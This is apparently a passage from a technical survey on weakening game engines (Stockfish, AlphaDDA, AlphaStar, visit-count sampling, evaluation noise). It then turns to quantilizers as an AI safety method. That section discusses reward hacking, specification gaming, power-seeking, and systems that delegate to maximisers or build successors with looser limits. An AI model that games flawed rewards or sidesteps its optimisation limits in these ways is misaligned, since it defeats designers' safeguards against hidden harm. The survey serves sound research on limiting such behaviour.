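A fixed budget suits one level of opponent. *AlphaDDA* (Fujita, 2021) instead changes the strength of an AlphaZero-type program during the game, using only the program's own estimate of who is ahead. This estimate is averaged over the last few turns and runs from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). The program weakens itself when the estimate is high and recovers its strength if the opponent catches up. The method needs no information about the opponent and no further training.

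Fujita tried three versions. The first changes the number of simulations. With v for the averaged estimate, the number in Connect Four is

10^(2.8 − 2v), rounded up, with a maximum of 200.

The program uses all 200 simulations when v is 0.25 or less, 64 when v is 0.5, and 7 when it predicts a certain win. The second version switches off random units in the network's final layers, a technique called dropout. In Othello, the change is abrupt: the network stays intact until v reaches 0.9, and 95 percent of those units are off by the time v is 0.95. The third version keeps its full search but looks for moves that would bring the game back into balance, assuming the opponent will keep playing as well or as badly as before.

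The versions played Connect Four, Othello and Othello on a six-by-six board. Their eight opponents were the unweakened AlphaZero program, four plain Monte Carlo searches, two minimax programs of depth 3 and a player that moves at random. Fujita tuned the settings against five of these and kept the other three for testing. The table gives points from 100 games of Othello, counting a draw as half a point, so a score of 50 would mean that a version exactly matched its opponent.

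| Opponent | Fewer simulations | Dropout | Seeking balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 56 | 48.5 | 0 |
| Monte Carlo, 300 simulations | 37.5 | 36.5 | 2 |
| Monte Carlo, 200 | 40 | 50.5 | 1.5 |
| Monte Carlo, 100 | 54.5 | 59 | 4.5 |
| Monte Carlo, 50 | 72 | 76 | 8 |
| Minimax, first version | 66 | 76 | 23 |
| Minimax, second version | 60 | 82.5 | 13 |
| Random | 96.5 | 99 | 52.5 |

The first two versions come reasonably close to even games against most opponents. The reduction in strength is large, since at their ratings the unweakened program would score about 88 against the search with 300 simulations. But Fujita's standard is generous and counts 71 wins and 27 losses as a successful adjustment. Results can also be even overall but depend heavily on who moves first. Against the second minimax program, the first version won 90 percent of its games when it moved first and 28 percent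 when it moved second. The third version matches only the random player, because it spoils its own position to restore the balance and then can't recover against an opponent that can use the advantage.

Fujita's sample games illustrate these errors. In a game of Connect Four, the first version rated its win as certain and had therefore reduced its search to 7 simulations. The opponent had three in a row and needed one more disc. The program played at the other end of the board and lost, although a two-ply search would have revealed the threat. Its estimate came from a network trained alongside a full search, and the position was winning only for a player that could search that far. In a game of Othello, the third version was well ahead when it gave its opponent a corner, one of the most valuable squares on the board, and its averaged estimate fell from 0.83 to −0.61 within two turns.

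The paper's subtitle mentions a human training partner, but all the opponents were programs. A person might find these sudden collapses more insulting than a loss. The program also plays more weakly exactly when its opponent has made a mistake, so it tends to leave unpunished the errors that a learner most needs to see punished.

### Capping reactions and actions

In real-time games, a program can win by acting faster and more accurately than any human could, so developers have capped its speed of action without changing how it makes decisions. In one of the best-known cases, DeepMind showed AlphaStar, a program for the strategy game StarCraft II, beating two professional players 5–0 each in January 2019. AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions a minute, fewer than either professional, and its average reaction time was about 350 milliseconds.

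Critics replied that averages were the wrong measure. AlphaStar could save its actions for the decisive battles, where it directed many units at once with a precision that people can't match, while a professional's count includes many redundant clicks. It also had access to everything visible on the map without moving a camera. A version that had to move the camera lost its one exhibition game against one of the same professionals, but it had also trained less, so the loss can't be attributed to the camera alone.

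DeepMind tightened the limits for the version it published later that year. AlphaStar had to use the in-game camera and could take at most 22 distinct actions in any five seconds, with a delay of about 110 milliseconds between seeing and acting, on top of the time it chose to wait between observations. Under these rules it reached Grandmaster, the top league, with all three of the game's races and ranked above 99.8 percent of rated players. Some dispute remained, because one of AlphaStar's actions could combine selecting a unit, giving an order and choosing a target, which the game's own counter may record as three actions. The cap also did not make each action less accurate.

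DeepMind's capture-the-flag agents, which played a team game in a modified version of the shooter Quake III Arena, allowed a more direct test. They beat strong human players, but they also reacted faster and hit opponents more reliably. When the researchers reduced both reaction time and aim to human levels, the agents still did better, so some of their advantage lay in positioning and teamwork. Such caps work well for making a comparison fair if they cover accuracy as well as speed. They are less suited to producing a weak opponent, because they have a similar drawback to shallow search. A tightly capped program still plans like an expert and only acts slowly, whereas a beginner usually plans poorly too.

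### When to use a system that really is weaker

Switching to a weaker algorithm is sometimes simpler than weakening a strong one, and Fujita suggests it when an opponent is too weak for the strength setting to match. His own opponents form a crude ladder in Othello, with ratings of 1,970 for AlphaZero, 1,618 and 1,534 for Monte Carlo searches with 300 and 100 simulations, 1,422 for minimax and 954 for random play. The steps are uneven, and there is no opponent between minimax and random play, where many children would start.

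An earlier checkpoint, a copy of the network saved partway through training, offers finer steps in strength without extra training. Using one removes knowledge instead of search, so the errors come from what the network has not yet learned, which may differ from what human beginners have not learned. A program like Braun's starts from random moves and never sees a human game, and its early mistakes reflect that. A smaller network also has less knowledge, but it runs faster, so under a time limit it can search more and make up part of the difference. A designer can prevent this by fixing the number of searches.

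Training a separate network for each level gives the most control but takes the most work. Wu and colleagues estimate that human Go players, from beginner to top professional, span about 3,000 Elo points. Covering that range in steps of 100 points would require training and testing about 30 networks.

For language models, the weak reference is often available to run. Anyone who only needs the answers of Gan and colleagues' smaller model can run that model. Its difficulty profile and wrong answers match the reference by definition, and it has no hidden stronger ability for a clever prompt to bring out. A weakened model is useful when the reference can't be run, as with a human learner, when the strength has to vary continuously, or when the researcher wants to study the hidden ability.

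## Choosing at random among the near-best moves

A program can also search normally but sometimes play a move that it ranks below the best. The designer has to decide which moves the program may choose from, and how the probability of each move should depend on how much worse it is than the best one.

### Stockfish's Skill Level

Stockfish combines a random choice with a cut in depth. Its Skill Level runs from 0 to 20, where 20 is full strength. At any lower level L, it scores at least four moves separately instead of looking only for the best one. It picks one of these moves when it completes depth 1 + L, which is depth 1 at level 0 and depth 11 at level 10. The search may continue until time runs out, but Stockfish still plays the move it already picked.

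The pick depends on a number called the weakness, w = 120 − 2L. To the score of each candidate i, the engine adds

push_i = (w · g_i + δ · r_i) / 128,

and it plays the move with the highest total. Here g_i is the gap between the candidate's score and the best score, and r_i is a random whole number from 0 to w − 1, drawn separately for each candidate. δ is the gap between the best and the last candidate, or the value of a pawn if that is smaller. These constants come from a 2025 copy of the source code. The formula is the same in the code that amchess (2023), in *Stockfish randomicity*, quoted.

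The fixed part of the push cancels most of the gap. At level 0, where w is 120, a move one pawn worse then trails by only 0.06 pawns. It trails by 0.22 pawns at level 10 and 0.36 at level 19. The random part then determines which candidate is chosen.

Suppose that four candidates score 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 1 pawn below the best. At level 10, they trail by 0, 0.04, 0.11 and 0.22 pawns after the fixed part, and the random part adds between 0 and 0.77 pawns to each. The last move wins if its draw is high enough to overcome its deficit against all three others. Ignoring rounding, the engine plays the four moves this often:

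| Cost of the move | Level 0 | Level 10 | Level 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29% | 39% | 50% |
| 0.2 pawns | 27% | 31% | 32% |
| 0.5 pawns | 24% | 21% | 15% |
| 1 pawn | 20% | 9% | 2% |

The random choice loses an average of 0.38 pawns at level 0, 0.26 at level 10 and 0.16 at level 19. These differences are modest, so depth probably accounts for much of the gap in strength between levels. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20190701-1207* (2019) records a jump of about 143 Elo from level 10 to level 11, which adds one ply and lowers w only from 100 to 98. Stockfish's developers introduced fractional levels to smooth out such jumps, and the engine now also uses them to convert a requested Elo rating into a level.

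Scoring four moves takes extra time. According to *Useful data*, a page of engine test results, this lowered Stockfish 15.1's strength by about 199 Elo in games with a minute per side and a small increment. Because a skill level picks its move at a fixed depth, the slowdown should matter mainly when the engine runs out of time before it reaches that depth.

The formula also limits how bad a move the engine can choose. The most favourable case for an inferior move is that it draws w − 1 and the best move draws 0, so its gap can be at most

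δ · (w − 1) / (128 − w).

When δ is one pawn, the limit is 14.9 pawns at level 0, 3.5 at level 10 and 1.8 at level 19. Suppose the opponent has just captured a knight, and the engine can either recapture or play one of three other moves that each leave it three pawns worse off than recapturing would. Level 0 fails to recapture 55 percent of the time and level 10 about 3 percent. From level 12 up, the engine always recaptures.

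### Obvious and hidden mistakes

A mistake that lowers the evaluation by three pawns may be a failure to take back a knight, which most beginners would notice, or a quiet move that loses to a combination six plies later. Stockfish's rule gives both moves the same chance of being chosen if their scores are the same. It also makes a new random choice on every move, so Stockfish at level 10 can ignore an obvious recapture and then play a series of moves based on an 11-ply search.

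The limit of four candidates also produces an unusual pattern of blunders. Suppose a position has 30 legal moves, of which 26 are blunders. The curve that Anderson and colleagues fitted to amateurs in simple endings gives a blunder rate of about 30 percent. If Stockfish's search ranks the four sound moves at the top, the random choice can't produce a blunder at any level. If only one move is sound, the amateurs' rate rises to about 66 percent, but Stockfish at level 10 still never errs when every blunder loses more than 3.5 pawns. It errs most readily in positions with a few moves of similar value, where mistakes matter least.

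Programmers disagree about how unnatural the resulting play is. In *Score Inaccuracy*, Madsen asked how to weaken his engine MadChess. Ed Schröder replied that his engine ProDeo has a setting that adds a random value between 0 and 2 pawns to each available move. ProDeo then keeps its normal style but blunders two or three times a game, which he compared to the average player. Robert Hyatt, who wrote the engine Crafty, objected that people don't play several moves like a grandmaster and then one like a novice, as such an engine does. Uri Blass, who put his own rating at nearly 2000, thought that most of his moves were of grandmaster quality and that a minority kept his rating down. However, he rarely made the mistakes that make a weakened engine look absurd, which are those a one-ply search would expose.

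Lichess's lowest levels have a reputation for such mistakes. In *How does stockfish level 2 work in lichess?*, Blass describes a game in which level 2 could have given checkmate by moving a rook to h8, but moved it to h3 and eventually lost to a beginner. Another participant had seen low settings fail to capture a free queen. According to the discussion, level 2 uses Fairy-Stockfish, a variant of Stockfish, with a skill level of −5, a maximum depth of 5 and a tenth of a second per move.

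Stockfish's formula would not make an engine at levels 0 to 19 reject a checkmate it had found, because the engine values mate at far more than 14.9 pawns. At level −5, however, the formula gives a weakness of 130, so the fixed part of the push would exceed the gap. Worse moves would then tend to get higher totals, and a gap as large as a missed mate would rule out the best move altogether. Nobody in the discussion confirmed that Fairy-Stockfish applies the formula this way, and a few remembered games aren't enough to estimate how often it misses a mate.

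Some bad results came from a programming error. The rule treated the first move in the list as the highest-scoring one, but in endgames with tablebases Stockfish orders its moves by tablebase rank. When this made δ negative, the program's arithmetic turned it into a huge number, and no candidate passed the selection test. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260710-1817* (2026) documents the resulting crashes and missing or illegal moves, and a fix that takes the range of scores directly from the candidates. In a test of weakened endgame play, losses caused by this error could easily be mistaken for low skill.

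### Choosing by visit counts

Programs that use Monte Carlo tree search can choose between moves by how often the search visited them. In a method that Sephton and colleagues proposed in 2015, the program plays move i with probability

N_i^z / Σ_j N_j^z,

where N_i is the number of visits to the move and z is the strength index. A high z favours the most visited move, a z of 0 makes all candidates equally likely, and a negative z favours the least visited.

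A search briefly visits many bad moves to check them, so Sephton and colleagues restricted the choice to a fixed number of the most visited moves. This still lets in terrible moves when only one move is playable. Wu and colleagues instead exclude every move with less than a tenth of the visits of the most visited move. The number of candidates then varies with the position, and a forced recapture may be the only one left. This threshold is somewhat like a quantilizer, which samples from the best fraction of ordinary actions.

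Suppose four moves received 400, 200, 80 and 20 visits. The threshold is 40, so the program discards the last move. The table shows how often it would play each of the other three. The final column gives the strength that Wu and colleagues measured for the Go program ELF OpenGo at the same z, relative to its full strength.

| z | 400 visits | 200 visits | 80 visits | Elo in Go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
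| 2 | 78% | 19% | 3% | −153 |
| 1 | 59% | 29% | 12% | −237 |
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | −644 |
| −1 | 13% | 25% | 63% | −868 |
| −2 | 3% | 13% | 83% | −983 |

Without the threshold, a z of −2 would give the move with 20 visits a 93 percent chance of being chosen. With it, strength changes fairly steadily across 830 Elo points, and a straight line fits the measurements with an error of about 48 points. Each setting was tested in only 250 games, which leaves most of the ratings uncertain by 50 to 130 points. If the threshold is too high, fewer than two candidates remain on average and z has little effect. If it is too low, strength falls quickly and then stops changing with z.

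Wu and colleagues also argue that the threshold guarantees a minimum quality, because if a move's strength is proportional to some power of its visits, a minimum share of visits implies a minimum strength. This assumes that visits measure quality well, which is more plausible for a full search than for a small one that has not yet found a refutation.

The guaranteed minimum strength is also a limitation. Even when ELF OpenGo always played its least visited candidate, it lost only 1,088 Elo points, which left it far too strong for most people. To reach beginners' level, Wu and colleagues combined it with three weaker versions of another program, which together covered about 900 to 4300 Elo. That takes much less work than training 30 networks, but the method still needs weaker programs. It can produce a slightly inferior plan or a slow move, but not a beginner's misreading of a ladder if the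 full search has seen the refutation and hardly visited the move.

*On Reinforcement Learning for the Game of 2048* (Guei, 2023) applies the index and threshold to 2048, a one-player puzzle about merging numbered tiles. The game has no opponent from which to calculate an Elo rating, so the natural measure of strength is the average score.

In *Strength Estimation and Human-Like Strength Adjustment in Games*, Chen, Shih and Wu (2025) tested whether weakening a program with z makes it play more like weaker people. They chose a value of z for each human rank, then measured how often the weakened program and the same search at full strength each matched the moves in games by players of that rank.

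| Human players | Full strength | Weakened with z |
|---|---|---|
| Go, 9 dan (the strongest) | 53.1% | 47.0% |
| Go, 3–5 kyu (the weakest tested) | 46.9% | 36.6% |
| Go, all ranks | 50.4% | 42.6% |
| Chess, 2400–2599 | 52.0% | 50.2% |
| Chess, 1000–1199 | 41.9% | 30.7% |
| Chess, all ranks | 46.6% | 40.2% |

The weakened program matched people's moves less often than the full-strength program did at every rank, and the drop was largest for the weakest players. Chen and colleagues attribute this to choosing moves at random.

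Part of the loss, however, comes from how move agreement works. Suppose that people in a given position play one move 60 percent of the time and another 40 percent. A program that always plays the more popular move agrees with them 60 percent of the time, while a perfect imitation that plays each move as often as they do agrees only 52 percent of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). The results therefore show that z doesn't help a program predict weaker players' moves. To show that the program's mistakes are less human, one would also have to compare how often the program and the players make each move.

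### Noise in the evaluation

A designer can add the noise earlier, to the evaluations of the positions at the end of each line. The search then chooses the best move according to slightly wrong values, so its errors look more like poor judgment than arbitrary choices.

If each evaluation is off by at most half a pawn, minimax's value for any move is too. The engine can so choose a move up to one pawn worse than the best, but it can't give away a piece for nothing if the loss falls within its search. To get larger mistakes, the designer has to increase the noise or also reduce the search.

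Noise also weakens a program less than one might expect. Hyatt mentions an experiment by Don Beal, whose program evaluated positions entirely at random and still did not play foolishly. A player with more moves has more chances of finding a high random value. If values are uniform between 0 and 1, the best of 5 averages 0.83 and the best of 30 averages 0.97. A search over random values therefore steers towards positions where its own side has many moves and the opponent has few, which is often sensible in chess. Because of this, Madsen rejected noise in the evaluation and added errors only to the moves available in the current position.

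Pawel Koziol, who wrote the engine Rodent, weakened it by combining noise with a slower search. He gave rough figures in reply to brtzsnr, who had asked in *skill levels* for ways to weaken another engine. At 1,000 positions per second, with noise of up to half a pawn either way, Rodent played at between 1600 and 1800. At 100 positions per second with the same noise, it played like a beginner and could lose pieces for nothing. At 32,000 positions per second without noise, it reached about 2400.

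Rodent calculates its noise from the position itself, so it misjudges the same position in the same way each time. Its errors are therefore more consistent than those of Stockfish, which draws new random numbers each time, and a learner could find a weakness and exploit it again. But Rodent's errors have no common cause. A person who overrates knights will do so in thousands of related positions, whereas Rodent's noise in one position doesn't predict its noise in another.

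When an engine adds noise to the moves themselves, as ProDeo does, it errs more often if it has more alternatives. Suppose the best move is one pawn better than every other move, and each move receives a random bonus of up to two pawns. The engine then errs 12.5 percent of the time with one alternative and 45 percent of the time with 20. Amateurs in the endings studied by Anderson and colleagues also blundered more when a single sound move had more alternatives, and an engine that chooses among only four candidates largely fails to reproduce this pattern. But ProDeo's bonus can't lead the engine to play a move that its search rates more than two pawns below the best, and the bonus doesn't depend on how tempting a move looks.

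### Making the search overlook moves

People often blunder because they never considered the opponent's reply. Koziol tried to imitate this in an earlier version of Rodent by making the search skip some moves. The search always examined every move in the current position, but it could skip replies and later moves. If it skipped the reply that captured Rodent's queen, Rodent would leave the queen undefended because the search had missed the capture. Choosing at random among correctly scored moves can produce the same blunder, but not because the search missed a reply.

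Some omissions looked ridiculous, so Koziol prevented more of them as the strength setting rose. From 1000 upwards, Rodent always considered capturing the piece that had just moved. From 1200 it considered all captures by pawns, from 1400 promotions to a queen, and from 1500 every reply to a check. From 1600 it considered every move in the first three plies of a line, rising to four plies at 1900 and five at 2300. The rule about checks made a particularly large difference. Without it, Rodent tended to sacrifice pieces for attacks that did not work.

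Koziol later abandoned the method. It needed a lot of adjustment and still produced unrealistic moves at a rating of around 1600. The strength of a setting also depended on the engine's style. At low levels, versions with a strong preference for attacking or defending clearly outperformed balanced ones, so a setting did not correspond to a single rating.

H. G. Muller suggested making the omissions consistent from one search to the next. A move that the engine has overlooked stays overlooked until it comes closer to being playable. The engine then becomes more likely to notice it, but is never certain to. Similarly, a person may miss a threat three moves ahead but see it when it is about to happen. The proposal came with no test results.

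MadChess avoids absurd moves by limiting how much worse than the best move its choice can be. Madsen's *MadChess UCI_LimitStrength Algorithm* describes a small limit for every move and a set probability of using a larger one instead. The engine looks for an inferior move within the current limit and plays the best move if it finds none. It therefore recaptures when every alternative is worse by more than the limit, without needing a special rule. At lower settings, it also searches more slowly and ignores parts of its positional evaluation. These changes can cause real misjudgments, but the engine chooses its deliberate errors by score alone.

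### A player whose errors depend on their cost

All these rules set the chance of an error by choice or by trial and error. Regan and Haworth, in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, estimated it from large collections of tournament games by players of different ratings. Their model describes a fallible player, whose chance of playing a move falls as the move's cost rises. In the version that *Stopped Watches and Data Analytics* (2017) sets out, the cost x_i of a move is its gap from the best move, adjusted for how good the position is overall. The probability of the move is

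p_i = p_1^exp(z_i), with z_i = (x_i/s)^c,

where p_1 is the probability of the best move and all the probabilities have to add up to 1. (This z is unrelated to the strength index.) The best move has an x of 0 and so an exponent of 1. If p_1 is 0.5, a move with a z of 1 has a probability of 0.5^2.72, or about 15 percent.

The parameter s is the player's sensitivity to small differences, and a lower value means a more discerning player. The parameter c is consistency, and a higher value makes large mistakes rarer. With s at half a pawn, the four candidates from the Stockfish example would have these chances:

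| Cost of the move | c = 1 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 51% |
| 0.2 pawns | 35% | 28% |
| 0.5 pawns | 15% | 16% |
| 1 pawn | 0.6% | 6% |

Both players find the best move about half the time, but the less consistent one is about ten times as likely to lose a pawn. Stockfish's Skill Level has no separate control for consistency, since one number sets the depth, the fixed push and the random push. The model also covers every legal move, so extra alternatives make errors more likely, and it has no cutoff beyond which a mistake becomes impossible.

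Haworth's *Reference Fallible Endgame Play* proposes a related range of players, from random to perfect, for endings with tablebases, and suggests using them as practice partners. Because these players rely on a tablebase, their errors come only from how they choose moves, not from a faulty search.

The main limitation is that a move's probability depends only on the moves' values. Regan explained, in a reply to modolief in *"Intrinsic Chess Ratings" by Regan, Haworth*, that the model reliably predicted the best moves but not yet each inferior move. That is enough for detecting cheats, who play too many of the best moves, but it only partly explains how traps work or whether people move their knights too often. The model gives two blunders of equal value the same chance, even when one is a natural-looking capture and the other is a move no human would consider.

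## Sampling from the best fraction of ordinary actions

Random choice can also limit harm. In 2016 Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), presented a random-choice rule called the quantilizer. It is meant for systems that rank actions by estimated utility, a measure of how well an action serves the designers' goal. Such estimates usually leave something out. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the proposal, gives the example of a system that has to make money on the stock market and doesn't take into account whether it causes a crash. A maximiser, which always takes the action with the highest estimate, will cause the crash if that makes the most money.

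A quantilizer starts from a base distribution D, which gives the probability of each action under some ordinary way of behaving, such as the chance that a person would take it. The quantilizer ranks the actions by estimated utility and draws at random from the top fraction q of the distribution. Each action a in that fraction has probability D(a)/q, an action that straddles the cutoff gets whatever probability is left, and the rest have probability zero. With q = 1, the quantilizer imitates the base distribution. As q approaches zero, it becomes a maximiser restricted to actions with some probability under D.

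### The bound on harm

Let c(a) be the harm from action a that the estimate leaves out, where c is never negative. A quantilizer's probability for any action, Q(a), is at most D(a)/q. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a)c(a).

The expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. The designer doesn't need to know which actions are harmful.

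Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely actions with estimated utilities from 1 to 1,000. The top-ranked action does 10,000 points of harm that its estimate leaves out, and the others do none.

| Rule | Average estimate | Chance of the harmful action | Expected harm | Estimate minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base distribution (q = 1) | 500.5 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 490.5 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 950.5 | 1 in 100 | 100 | 850.5 |
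| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 995.5 | 1 in 10 | 1,000 | −4.5 |
| Maximiser | 1,000 | Always | 10,000 | −9,000 |

Lowering q from 1 to 0.1 adds 450 points of estimated utility and 90 of expected harm. Lowering it further to 0.01 adds 45 points of utility and 900 of harm.

Taylor also showed that no other rule with the same bound achieves a higher estimated utility. If a rule chose some action more than 1/q times as often as the base distribution does, and only that action were harmful, the rule would break the bound. Each action's probability can therefore be at most D(a)/q. Estimated utility is highest when the rule gives this maximum probability to the top-ranked action, then the next, and so on until the probabilities sum to 1.

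A more obvious compromise is to maximise a weighted sum of an action's estimated utility and how ordinary it is. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, points out that a rule like this still picks a single action, so it has no such bound. In the example, all 1,000 actions are equally ordinary, and maximising the weighted sum selects the harmful one every time.

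Excluding the very top of the ranking as well may not make the system safer, because the bound has to hold wherever the harm lies. If the designer doesn't know that errors concentrate at the top, removing the best 1 percent loses utility, and the harm may be in the next 9 percent. A reply to *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?* notes that a cut can be optimal under a different assumption, in which the estimate gets worse faster as actions become less familiar.

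### Finding a trustworthy base distribution

The bound is only relative, so if actions drawn from the base distribution often cause harm, a quantilizer's actions may do so up to 1/q times as often. To get a base distribution, *Explained simply: quantilizers* suggests asking many people to solve the task and training a model to generate what people would do. Carey states that the designer then has to assume that the people demonstrating the task avoid the harms the stated goal omits. For example, a teacher may forget to mention that the robot shouldn't break the vase, as long as the teacher doesn't repeatedly break it while demonstrating.

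A trained model only approximates what people do, and its mistakes matter most for rare actions. If people take a disastrous action one time in a million and the model assigns it a probability of one in a thousand, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 may take it one time in a hundred. Checking the model's estimate directly would require millions of demonstrations.

How the designer divides up the options also matters. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies agents whose observed reward is wrong in some states, and gives an example with two states. One offers a true reward of almost 1. The other appears to offer 1 but is worth nothing, and all but one of the available actions lead there. With 100 actions, an agent that usually takes the best-looking action and sometimes a random one will nearly always end up in the worthless state, as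 will an agent that uses softmax sampling. A quantilizer that samples evenly between the two states gets the good one half the time, but one that samples evenly over the 100 actions does no better than the other agents.

Everitt and colleagues also prove a more general result for an agent that picks uniformly at random among the states whose observed reward exceeds a threshold. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, at most 0.1 percent of states are corrupt, and at least 3.2 percent of states pass a threshold of 0.968. Then at most about one qualifying state in 32 is corrupt, and the agent's expected true reward is at least 0.968 × 0.968, or about 0.94. The result assumes that the agent can stay in whichever state it picks, which is rarely true outside simple problems.

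An even base distribution is a poor choice when many of the available actions are dangerous. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) analyses quantilizers over an even distribution, among other decision rules. Taylor's hope that a quantilizer would avoid seizing resources depends on a base distribution in which such actions are rare.

Ordinary actions may also have large effects in both directions. Suppose half of them do 100 points of unseen good and half do 100 points of unseen harm, so the base distribution breaks even. If the estimate favours the harmful half, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 loses 100 points on average. The bound still holds, because the base distribution's expected harm is 50 and the quantilizer's is twice that. But the bound limits only harm, and the quantilizer has lost the benefits that offset the harm in the base distribution. MIRI's announcement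 lists this among the known weaknesses.

### How small to make q

If k is the base distribution's expected hidden harm, the guaranteed result is the quantilizer's average estimated utility minus k/q. In the example with 1,000 actions, k is 10 and the guarantee is

1,000.5 − 500q − 10/q,

which is highest at a q of about 0.14. If the harmful action did 100,000 points of damage instead of 10,000, the best q would be about 0.45. From 500,000 points upwards it would be 1, so the system should only imitate, and beyond about that point doing nothing is better still.

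Nobody knows k, because the designer left the harm out of the utility estimate, either not having thought of it or not being able to measure it. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that we cannot know in advance how far a flawed objective can be optimised before this becomes dangerous, and concludes that general-purpose AI needs a limit on optimisation. If that is right, a limit is necessary but its value is partly a guess. A cautious designer can start with q near 1 and lower it only as far as the task requires.

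Sometimes a quantilizer is the wrong choice at any q between 0 and 1. Carey shows that its guarantee is the best available when the estimate of an action's value can be too high by any amount but too low only by a limited amount. If overestimates are limited and underestimates are not, either maximising or imitating has a better guarantee. If neither is limited, only imitation has any guarantee. In a blog post, *When to use quantilization*, Carey judged this last case to be the right model for a fully autonomous general system. For narrower tasks, Carey thought it an open question whether a system only modestly better than its demonstrators could do anything important.

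### Many decisions in a row

The bound covers one decision. Over n separate decisions, a quantilizer can make a sequence up to 1/qⁿ times as likely as it is under the base distribution. Suppose a trading system decides 20 times whether to buy or sell a share, and the base distribution is a coin toss. With q = 0.5, the quantilizer always takes the option with the higher estimate. Any particular sequence of 20 trades has a chance of about one in a million under the base distribution, but the quantilizer can produce it with certainty.

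If the total harm is the sum of the harms from each trade, the expected total is still at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. The danger is harm that depends on the combination of trades, such as a series of individually normal trades that together corner a market.

The designer can restore the original bound by applying the rule once to whole plans, but performance is then much worse. Suppose there are 20 trades, each with two options, one better than the other. Applying the rule to each trade separately at q = 0.5 gets all 20 right. A random plan from the best half gets only about 11.8 right on average, compared with 10 for coin tosses. Getting all 20 right would require a q of about one in a million, and the bound would then allow a millionfold increase in harm. Ranking whole plans is also much harder than ranking single actions.

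Even then, the plans have to differ in where their reward comes from. Everitt and colleagues describe a case in which many plans score well because they all visit the same corrupt state, so sampling among the best plans only varies the route to it. Their version of the quantilizer therefore samples among policies that get their reward from different states.

### Whether successors would keep the rule

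A system that only has to do well enough might build a maximiser to do the work. MIRI replies that delegating to a maximiser is not a way to quantilize if such delegation is rare in the base distribution. If people would do it one time in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 does it at most one time in 100,000. The bound also covers any harm the maximiser does, because that counts as harm from the decision to build it.

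The reply is weaker where delegation is normal. Programmers run optimisation software every day, and a base distribution drawn from their work will include it. The rule also gives a quantilizer no particular reason to build successors that are quantilizers. Even a successor that is a quantilizer can have a looser limit if its designers use the old system's actions as the new base distribution. With q = 0.1 and the same ranking each time, the second generation samples from the best hundredth of the original human actions and the third from the best thousandth, so the bound relative to the original human behaviour rises from 10 to 1,000.

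### Tests and relatives in language models

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed rewards. In Mountain Car, the system had to drive a car to a finish line but was rewarded for being far to the right. In Hopper, it had to keep a one-legged robot moving but was rewarded for leaning forward. In Video Pinball, its reward was the game's score. A player can raise that score by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which Carey counted as a loss. The quantilizers learned by imitating the highest-scoring fraction of human demonstrations.

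Quantilizers beat the maximising agents on all three tasks, because each maximising agent found and exploited the flaw. They did less well against plain imitation. In Hopper, imitating the best 1 percent of demonstrations did substantially better than imitating all of them, but larger fractions added little. In the other two tasks, including Pinball, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Pinball was the only task where the theory offered a guarantee. A lack of data may explain the poor result there, since the best tenth of the 380 recorded games is only 38. The tests used small networks and five training runs per setting, so they are weak evidence of how the method would work in a large system.

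For language models, the closest common technique is best-of-N sampling. The model writes N answers, a second model scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. The system can return an answer only if it is among the N drawn, so the answer's probability is at most N times what the model would normally give it. Best-of-N therefore has the quantilizer's bound with N in place of 1/q, but it achieves a lower average estimate under the same bound. With the 1,000 actions above, best-of-10 takes the harmful one just under 1 percent of the time, like the quantilizer with q = 0.1, but its average estimate is about 910 instead of 950.

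*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) addresses reward hacking in best-of-N, where answers that are not good can get high scores if the scoring model is accurate only on typical answers. It lowers the scores of answers that look atypical. A cap on N only makes a bad answer uncommon, but the cap holds regardless of the scores. The penalty can remove the bad answer, but only if the method detects that the answer is atypical.

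Both methods control only the selection of answers. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) compares selection with two other ways of optimising a flawed score, training the model's weights and revising a lasting prompt, and asks when a defence for one also works for another. The quantilizer's bound does not automatically apply to the other two. If training on the flawed score has already raised an exploit's probability from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 20, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 and the trained model as its base distribution may choose the exploit half the time.

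### Why q is not a strength setting

Random choice in a chess engine weakens strong play until the program reaches a chosen level, whereas a quantilizer starts from ordinary behaviour and improves on it. Lowering q makes the quantilizer stronger, but its bound does not indicate a rating, because the same q gives different strengths with different base distributions.

The two kinds of rule also treat unusual moves differently. If only one move passes Wu and colleagues' visit threshold, their program plays it every time, even if hardly any human would. If one person in a hundred would choose a move, a quantilizer based on human moves with q = 0.1 plays it at most 10 percent of the time, however good it looks. This limit could be a drawback in a game, where a brilliant move harms nobody.

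A quantilizer makes only mistakes that its base distribution contains, but not in the same proportions. Suppose that 40 percent of players at some level choose the best move in a position, 30 percent the second best, 20 percent the third and 10 percent a blunder. With q = 0.5, a quantilizer that ranks the moves correctly plays the best one 80 percent of the time and the second best 20 percent, and never blunders. With q at 0.4 or below, it always plays the best move. It errs only where good moves are rare among these players or where its own ranking is wrong. It reproduces the players' mistakes as often as they make them only when q = 1, because it then simply imitates them.

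## Training a system to imitate weaker players

A quantilizer with q = 1 reproduces people's mistakes only as well as its base distribution describes them. Chess and Go players have left enough game records for a network to learn such a distribution directly. AlphaZero-type programs train their policy on the moves their own search prefers, so the policy estimates which move is best. If a designer trains the same network on moves from human games instead, the policy estimates which move a person would play. If all the games come from players with about the same rating, it estimates which move a player at that rating would make. The program then plays weakly because it learned from weak players' moves, and the designer doesn't need to add noise or limit its search.

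### Maia

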